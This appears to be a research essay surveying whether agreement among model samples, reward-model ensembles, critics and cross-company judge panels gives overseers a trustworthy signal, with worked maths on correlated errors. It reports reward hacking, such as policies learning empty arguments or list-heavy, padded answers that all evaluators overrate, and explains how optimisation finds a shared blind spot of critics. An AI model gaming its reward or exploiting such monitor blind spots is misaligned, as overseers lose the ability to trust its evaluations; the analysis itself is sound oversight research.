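Training on wrong majority answers can still improve a model's answers to other problems. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, all the majority answers were wrong and agreement was still rising, yet accuracy on two separate competition sets had improved. In a smaller experiment, training on any one of six problems, mostly with wrong answers rewarded, led the model to solve two others. Those two were the ones it had learned to correct when trained on them alone, so it was probably already close to solving them.

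The number of training problems made a consistent difference. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. It also moved half as far from its starting policy with 32 problems as with 512. He and colleagues conclude that training on a small test set is a safe use of the method.

That conclusion needs two qualifications. The AIME run in which accuracy fell to zero used only 30 problems, so a small training set doesn't protect a model that starts with almost no right answers. And "safe" means only that accuracy on other problems doesn't collapse. On the 32 training problems, the model became more and more consistent in its wrong answers, so agreement between its samples would badly mislead an overseer.

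### Repairs, and what they add

Some repairs limit the damage from weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) assigns positive labels only when a strict consensus supports an answer, and uses negative labels to rule out others. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* makes smaller updates when the vote is split, and its method equalled or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. Neither repair uses information from outside the model, so a wrong answer that nearly every sample gives will still pass as reliable. The second paper acknowledges that when the most common answer is wrong, it generally can't be identified as wrong without external supervision.

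Another approach is to use more of the information in the same samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority labels for discarding every minority answer, although one of them may be correct. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, weight responses by the model's confidence in them and by how similar their reasoning is to that of other responses with the same answer. Without the confidence weights, a correct group of 8 responses could outweigh a wrong group of 24 only if its members supported one another about 3.3 times as strongly. The confidence weights lower that threshold if the model is more confident in its correct responses. Across 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. The extra signals still come from the model, and Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge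 that these signals fail when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers.

Checking answers with something other than the model adds outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to verify candidate answers, so a popular but false answer can be rejected as the label. The result of a calculation doesn't depend on how many samples predicted it. But if the model misreads the problem and sets up the wrong calculation, the tool will confirm the mistake.

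Some tasks are much easier to check than to solve. For example, a proof checker can validate a proof that took years to find. He and colleagues used this difference in number puzzles, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check its own solutions. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200 and then recovered, while real performance kept improving. An instruction-tuned version of the model went from just over 60% to more than 80%. Because the model checked itself, the arithmetic was the only independent constraint. The pretrained version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, which suggests that such a check depends on how reliably the model can carry it out.

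### Eliciting what a model knows

Alignment researchers hope to use a different kind of agreement on questions that people can't answer. A pretrained model may have learned which claims are true even if its answers don't reliably reflect this. If true labels fit together better than false ones, a search for the most coherent set of labels might recover that knowledge without human judgement.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation. It assigns a label, such as true or false, to every example in a dataset. For a set of labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

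U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets its weight. Contradictions are simple conflicts, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but does this less often as the search goes on.

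The model then trains on these labels. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from training on two other sets of labels. GPT-4o, a post-trained OpenAI model, produced one of those sets by majority vote over ten samples.

| Task | Reference labels | Coherent labels | GPT-4o majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking grade-school maths solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
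| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Identifying an author's gender from a blog post | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The reference labels are correct answers, except in the third row, where they are individual people's judgements. The second row is the most encouraging for an overseer, since a coherent set of misconceptions would have been an obvious way for the method to fail. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't separate the effect of coherence from that of voting, because the coherent labels came from different models, pretrained versions of Llama.

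Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so this result is less direct than those in the table.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical defence. It treats coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to a whole set of behaviours. The most coherent set is then the simplest one relative to what the model learned from its training text. Choosing that set guards against overfitting to a few labelled examples, and a pretrained model is the best standard of simplicity available in practice. But on this argument, coherent labels are good only to the extent that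 the pretrained model approximates the source of the correct labels, and a false claim can be highly coherent if it is widespread in human writing.

Labels can also be coherent because they track a property other than correctness. If every example gets the same label, the labels predict one another perfectly. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty for contradictions, the search almost always ended this way on the task of choosing between responses. They also tested the method on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to that preference.

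Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard tests make such methods look too reliable. In those tests, truth is usually the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can reach an answer to every question. For each of these features, the researchers built datasets that lack it. One contains public statements that differ in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked for accuracy, most methods still sorted the statements by political leaning, which was more prominent to the model. Other datasets contain almost no malicious code among the safe examples, or mix maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer.

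No method performed reliably on all three challenges. The experiments replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a procedure that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy, so they don't test the original directly. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would predict the correct answers. Separately, they tried adding correct labels from easier tasks, which brings in outside information. Each approach sometimes helped, but neither solved the problem.

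## Do several reward models or critics catch what one misses?

Majority voting requires answers that can match, and two summaries of the same article almost never do. Developers instead have reward models score the outputs, or have critics look for faults in them, sometimes by checking them against written requirements. They often combine several reward models or several critics, treating disagreement among them as a warning and agreement as a sign of safety.

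### Combining the scores

If a reward model gives two responses the scores r(y₁) and r(y₂), the usual formula for the probability that people prefer the second is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y₁) − r(y₂))),

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring response. Only the difference between scores matters. Two reward models with identical preferences could therefore score every response to a prompt five points apart, which would make the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each human comparison towards zero.

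Suppose five reward models give one output scores of 3, 2, 2, 2 and −4, and all give a second output a score of 1. Both outputs have a mean score of 1. The median favours the first output, by 2 to 1, because it ignores how far the −4 falls below the other scores. The minimum favours the second, by 1 to −4, and so does the mean minus the standard deviation, by 1 to about −1.5. The rule for combining scores determines how much a single low score counts, but it can't correct an error that all the models share. If all five scores for an output are three points too high, each of these rules gives a result that is three points too high.

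### Twenty-five reward models

In a 2023 experiment, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarising articles without adding false claims.

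The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new examples that resembled their training data, but they often disagreed about which of a policy's outputs was best. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on the Reddit and conversation tasks. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

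Each ensemble had five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The researchers used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 64 responses and, separately, to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. A larger reward model then compared the results with responses from the original policy. When the largest models picked Reddit summaries, the chosen summary won 90% of these comparisons for ensembles with different pretraining seeds, 87.3% for ensembles with only different fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

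Reinforcement learning changed the policy more than picking among responses did, and it sometimes lowered the scores the larger model gave even as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. However, the larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the models it was checking, and an evaluator that shares an ensemble's errors can make the ensemble look safer than it is. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences, they found more reward hacking.

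### What every member rewarded

The researchers also found that outputs changed in ways no ensemble prevented, because all its members scored the changes as improvements. In the conversation task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text, although people had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying.

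Training for factual accuracy, by contrast, produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. This made them less informative but left fewer claims to get wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, probably because every reward model gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation based on earlier work. Ensembles tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble their training data, but they can underestimate their uncertainty about cases far from it. Reinforcement learning can push a policy towards outputs unlike any in the training data. All the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, so their agreement isn't evidence that those outputs are safe.

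### Why selection is worse than random error

Suppose a policy produces 100 candidate outputs, all bad, and five critics must each approve an output before it is accepted. If each critic independently misses 10% of bad outputs, all five approve a given output with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, and the probability that at least one of the 100 gets through is about 0.1%. Now suppose that 1% of bad outputs have flaws that all five critics miss. The probability that at least one gets through rises to about 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

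| Number of bad candidates | At least one gets through, independent misses | At least one gets through, 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% |

The critics with the blind spot would look reliable in a test on randomly chosen bad outputs, since they reject 99% of them. But a policy that searches for an approved output only has to find one. Adding more critics with the same blind spot would not change the right-hand column. When all five critics share the blind spot, it accounts for about 999 of every 1,000 bad outputs that they all approve.

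Unlike choosing among 100 candidates, reinforcement learning makes the outputs that critics approve more likely next time. An output that exploits the blind spot may be rare at first and later become the policy's usual response.

With numerical scores, selection favours outputs that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on this effect. If large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve with variance v, then choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates inflates the expected score of the winner by at most

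√(2v ln K),

apart from any error that is the same for every candidate. The limit is about 3.0 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. Adding reward models lowers v, but only as far as the variance of the error they share.

### A larger ensemble with the same bias

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models as random draws from one training process and averages their scores. It proves that the gap in true reward between the policy that is best under this average and the policy that is best under the process's expected score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. A large enough ensemble almost eliminates reward hacking if the expected score equals the true reward, but if the process has a bias, a larger ensemble reproduces that bias more reliably.

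The update formula for learning from preferences shows how much damage a shared bias can do. Suppose a policy gives answers A and B equally often. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 0.3, but every reward model tends to overrate B by 0.4, in addition to its own random errors. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training on the true rewards would raise A's probability to 88%. A single reward model might still prefer A because of its random errors, but a very large ensemble averages those errors out and scores B at about 0.7. Training on that average raises B's probability to 88%. The policy's expected true reward then falls from 0.40 to 0.32, whereas training on unbiased scores would have raised it to 0.48.

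Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show why harder optimisation makes this worse. Their formula includes the factor exp(error/β), where β is the penalty weight, so an error of 0.4 multiplies the odds of B by about 55 when β is 0.1 and by almost 3,000 when β is 0.05.

Disagreement can't warn an overseer about a shared bias. Afrin and Shihab split each reward model's error into a part c that all J models share and an independent part u of its own. Then

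variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The shared part doesn't appear in the disagreement at all. With five models, Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.5 give an error variance of 4.1 and a disagreement of 0.4. Setting Var(c) to 0 and Var(u) to 5 gives an error variance of 1 and a disagreement of 4. An overseer who trusted agreement would choose the ensemble with four times the error variance.

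Analyzing the scores cannot reveal whether all the models share an error. If every model gives answers with lists one extra point, the lists may be worth a point, or all the models may overrate them by a point. The scores are the same either way, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can show which is true.

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on 120 grade-school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each from a very weak model. Picking the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a correct answer on 10% of problems. The best single judge managed 7.5%, but that difference could be due to chance. The improvement over the average result of the five single judges was 2.8 percentage points and statistically reliable. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the candidates,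 so the ensemble picked a wrong answer on most of the problems it could have got right.

### Ensembles as the training reward

In Rentschler and Roberts (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a small Qwen model learned grade-school maths without an answer key. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training ran much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

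The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. This average drops considerably when even one evaluator assigns a low probability. If three evaluators put 90% on "Yes" and the fourth puts 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but the log average is equivalent to 29%. The reward became smoother during training, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned to write empty arguments that most of the evaluators rated highly. Showing a single evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems worked much better, and accuracy fell only slightly late in training.

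Disagreement can still improve training if the system uses it to discard uncertain scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions using scores from two judges. On a separate medical benchmark, the model scored 0.296 when trained with one judge, 0.338 with the other, and 0.307 with the average of both. The score rose to 0.347 when training ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. It reached 0.364 with a different pair of judges and more weight on whichever judge was more confident.

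These gains may not be robust. On a smaller set of questions, ignoring 5% of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273 and ignoring 9% lowered it to 0.301. This erratic pattern could reflect chance differences between training runs. On science questions, where the researchers repeated the training five times, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

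Ignoring responses that the judges disagree on also selects for agreement. A response that both judges wrongly approve stays in the training data, while one that only one judge correctly flags as dangerous may drop out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise developers to test the resulting models separately.

A stronger critic can reduce reward hacking without ending it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a critic that marked each response against a rubric, a list of weighted requirements. They checked the requirements that the critic newly marked as met during training. With a weak critic on medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these marks early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger critic, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

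The weak critic made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both critics made the same kinds in similar proportions. For example, they gave full credit when a response only partly met a requirement, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. This suggests that adding the weak critic to the strong one would leave some errors uncaught, though critics can make the same kind of mistake on different responses.

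Critics can also share an error because they follow the same instructions. When the three stronger judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for including something, and the trained model had learned to write longer responses with more false claims. Three judges could therefore all apply the same faulty rubric correctly and still agree on the worse response.

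### Asking one critic several times

The cheapest ensemble is repeated samples from one critic. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), for example, averages eight scores from the same judge. If each score is the output's true quality plus a fixed bias b and random noise with variance σ², averaging k scores reduces the noise variance to σ²/k but leaves the bias b unchanged.

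Reducing the noise does help. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict of three runs matched human judgements better than a single run did on average. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell successful attempts at computer tasks from failed ones. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one reading to 77.4% with sixteen, about a ninth fewer errors.

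Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that most of the improvement from repeated votes by one judge came within the first three to five votes, after which the remaining errors were mainly ones the judge made consistently. More votes can still make a verdict more stable, whether or not it is right. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single vote matched the majority of the same judge's 50 votes 86.6% of the time, and reaching 95% took eleven votes.

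Two critics with the same accuracy can benefit very differently from repeated sampling. Suppose one has a 70% chance of being right on every output, while another is always right on 70% of outputs and always wrong on the rest. A large majority vote makes the first critic almost perfect and leaves the second at 70%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two samples per output, on a set with known answers, are enough to put limits on the possible gain from voting. In this example, two samples from the first critic disagree on 42% of outputs, while two from the second always agree.

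A critic's scores may vary little because post-training or written reasoning has concentrated them, whether or not they are right. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning often concentrates an LLM judge's probability on fewer scores, so the average score is close to the most likely one. Removing the reasoning spread the scores out and often improved the judgements.

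Concentration also weakens any rule that penalises disagreement. Suppose a critic's scores for a bad output average 3 points too high, with a standard deviation of 2. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean overrates the output by only 1 point. If further training narrows the standard deviation to 0.2 and leaves the bias unchanged, the same rule overrates it by 2.8 points.

If a critic's verdicts never vary, sampling the critic repeatedly gives no protection against selection. A critic that approves the same 10% of bad outputs every time will let through at least one of 100 bad candidates with probability 99.997%, whether it is run on each candidate once or fifty times.

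## Do judges from different companies cast independent votes?

When one critic keeps making the same mistake, the natural fix is to add critics from other developers. Verga and colleagues did this with panels of three smaller models from three companies. A judge that favours its own writing then has only one of the three votes, and if the judges err independently, the majority can outvote many of their mistakes.

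According to Kohli, these panels outperformed single large judges on six datasets, but the comparison was with the average judge. A panel can beat its average member whenever some of the members' errors cancel out, even if their votes are far from independent.

### A panel of nine

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read a premise and a hypothesis and labeled whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" implies that someone is making music, contradicts the claim that the stage is empty, and leaves open whether the man is famous. An earlier project had collected labels from 100 people for each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

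The average error correlation across the 36 pairs of judges was 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average, and at this correlation a panel of any size could not exceed about 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

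Kohli repeated the test on another set of premises and hypotheses and on two tasks with only two options. The last column gives the accuracy that Kohli's simulation predicts for independent judges.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Premise and hypothesis, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
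| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main set, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the effective number of votes. When the judges reasoned in writing first, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

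### What independent judges would have scored

Some correlation is inevitable because some items are hard for every judge. Kohli's null model, a simulation, allows for this. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them, then measured how often each judge gave each label to each kind of item within each group. The simulation used those frequencies to draw nine independent random votes per item and took the majority. After 10,000 rounds per item, the predicted accuracy was about 94%, 22 points above the real panel's.

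Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which preserves the effect of difficulty but breaks any other connection between the judges. The average error correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

I think the 22 points overstate the loss. Kohli averaged the simulated accuracy at each level of agreement, weighting each level by how often the real panel reached it. The real panel was unanimous on 319 items, far more than independent judges of the same accuracy would be, so the average gives too much weight to unanimous votes, which are almost always right in the simulation. Human disagreement is also an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a model. If people find an item easy but every model gets it wrong, the simulation counts the shared failure as dependence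 between judges rather than difficulty. That distinction matters little to an overseer, who sees the same wrong votes in both cases.

Kohli also simulated drawing ten human labels per item from the pool of 100, and estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8 effective votes on the main set. This implies an error correlation of only about 0.08. The comparison with models favours people, because the correct label is defined as the one most of them chose. The whole pool of people therefore can't be wrong about an item, as all nine models can, and this alone limits how strongly human errors can correlate.

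### What a unanimous verdict is worth

The panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so one in eleven was wrong. If the judges had voted independently, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong.

Unanimity was still informative. The panel was unanimous on about 40% of the items it got right and 10% of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. An overseer who learned that all nine judges agreed could therefore raise confidence in the verdict from 72% to 91%. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

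All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, where an overseer would at least have seen disagreement.

The panel also beat its average member, which was right on 67.5% of items. That is the relevant comparison for an overseer who doesn't know which judge is best, since finding out requires an answer key. An overseer who can label a few hundred items could instead look for the best judge, which was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel on the second set. Across the four tasks, the established methods for giving more reliable judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, counting only the methods that gave stable results.

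### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Error correlation measures whether judges tend to be wrong on the same questions, but their agreement misleads an overseer only if they also give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both missed a question had chosen the same wrong option. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another.

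On the second leaderboard, where questions have four options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the first leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Some of this excess is to be expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone who doesn't know the answer. But an overseer who sees only the votes can't tell whether models agree on an option because it is tempting or because it is correct, so the overseer has to rely on the raw figures.

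When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate. In the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the second leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies matched on about 60% of shared misses, while two models one standard deviation above average matched on about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points.

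Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. They used a measure designed to avoid two problems. Raw agreement rises with accuracy, because two good models agree whenever both are right. Error correlation ignores whether the wrong answers match. Their measure is

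κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that answers sampled from the two models match, averaged over questions. Expected agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would match if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose each model puts an average of 70% of its probability on the correct answer to questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, then κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and a κ of 1 means that they always give the same answer.

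Errors in the answer key could produce some of the trend towards similar mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions. Two perfect models would be marked wrong on only those two questions and would give the same answers to both, so their errors would match 100% of the time. Two weak models would also make dozens of real errors, which would mostly dilute the effect. The more accurate the models are, the more carefully researchers need to recheck the questions that all of them miss.

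### Judges that share the error they are grading

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model grades another. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a response correct if it matches the judge's own answer. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of the 20, it scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 questions right, including all 80 that the judge does, but loses marks on the ten that the judge gets wrong. If it matches the judge's wrong answer on six of the remaining ten, it scores 86 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards when they replaced the answer key with a model's answers. Each judge overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company or family, and underrated stronger ones.

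Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on MMLU-Pro questions in the more usual arrangement, where the judge sees a written answer and decides from its own knowledge whether it is correct. Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B only 67% of the time, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

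Judges also favoured similar models that weren't their siblings. Across the models that each judge graded, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this arises because capable models resemble capable judges. After controlling for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Multiple-choice accuracy is only a proxy for the quality of the written answers, so those figures may still partly reflect real differences in quality. Still, keeping a judge from grading its own work doesn't make it impartial if it grades models that make the same mistakes.

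If three judges on a panel come from three different companies but all resemble one candidate more than another, they can favour that candidate together, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

### Five ways to count the votes

A better voting rule might still find the right answer when voters are correlated. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tried five rules on yes/no and true/false questions. They used five open-weight models from the Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. For each type of prompt, they drew 25 samples per question from each model at temperature 0.7 and another 25 at temperature 1. They also pooled the temperature 1 samples from all five models, which gave 125 votes per question.

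One rule took the majority answer, another took the answer with the highest stated confidence, and a third weighted each vote by its confidence. The other two rules also used the models' predictions of how the vote would go. One weighted each response by its predicted popularity, and the other, called "surprisingly popular", picked the answer that got more votes than the models expected.

The standard example of that last rule is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people vote yes, and people predict, on average, that 92% will. "No" then gets 20% of the vote when people expected 8%, so the rule picks "no". That is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. The rule can overturn a wrong majority, but only if a minority knows the truth and foresees that most people will get it wrong.

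None of the rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the majority vote changed the five models' accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 percentage points. Weighting by predicted popularity raised Gemma's accuracy from 61.1% to 69.9% but lowered gpt-oss-20B's from 74.0% to 66.9%. The models predicted the vote well, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Weighting by such signals therefore mostly gives the popular answer more weight.

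The four benchmarks aren't equally strong evidence. Three had only 100 questions each, with margins of error of up to ten points either way, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. One of these three covered events after the models' training data ended, and every rule scored about 50%. If no model has any information about the outcome, combining their votes can't improve accuracy, so this result is weak evidence about correlated errors.

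The fourth set, 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, shows the most dramatic results. The majority answer was right on only 9% to 29% of questions, depending on the model, while random guessing would get half right. The makers of that exam discarded questions that leading models answered correctly. With yes/no questions, this selects cases in which models lean towards the wrong answer, which partly explains their unanimity. The surprisingly popular rule also failed badly on this set, where the opposite of its choice was right 80% of the time. On the other sets, the opposite choice did no better than chance.

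Voting reduced accuracy most on Com2Sense, a test of common sense, where gpt-oss-20B fell from 62.5% with a single sample to 38.9% with the majority vote. If both figures are correct, then on the questions the majority got wrong, at least 39% of the samples were right on average. Votes that close should sometimes flip in a second set of samples, but across the models tested on Com2Sense, the majority answer changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. I would put little weight on this result unless someone reproduces it.

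Across all four benchmarks, the majority answer differed between temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 in 2.9% of the 1,575 question-model pairs. Temperature doesn't change which next token is most likely, so it would rarely change the majority answer. The low figure confirms that an overseer can't correct a wrong majority by raising the temperature. It doesn't measure how widely individual samples varied.

The paper's maths results are harder to attribute to chance. When more than one model got a problem from the MATH benchmark wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. These problems aren't multiple choice, so models guessing at random would almost never match.

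### How much a different family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a pair of overseers might both accept a false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ the correlation between these errors. The share that both accept, which they call false agreement, is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

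The first term is the overlap that independent overseers would have, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each overseer accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting each overseer's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%.

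Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs from 15 open-weight models in five families on five sets of claims. They compared the models' text answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

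Switching from text answers to probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25), so the whole improvement came from greater accuracy. An overseer choosing a second judge should therefore consider its error rate before considering which company made it.

### Where shared errors come from

Judges could share errors because they learned from the same text, because developers post-trained them in similar ways or on one another's outputs, or because the test items are ambiguous or mislabelled. The remedy depends on the cause. Better labels fix a faulty test but not a misconception that every model learned from the web.

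Ambiguity explains some of the errors in Kohli's experiment. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had a majority even among the 100 people. But when Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to just 2.67 independent votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.30. The judges also shared a tendency to choose "contradiction", which they did wrongly in about half of the 51 cases, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all the items.

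Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when no answer is correct. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Neither shared knowledge nor a faulty answer key could make models agree on these prompts, but several pairs still agreed more often than chance. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

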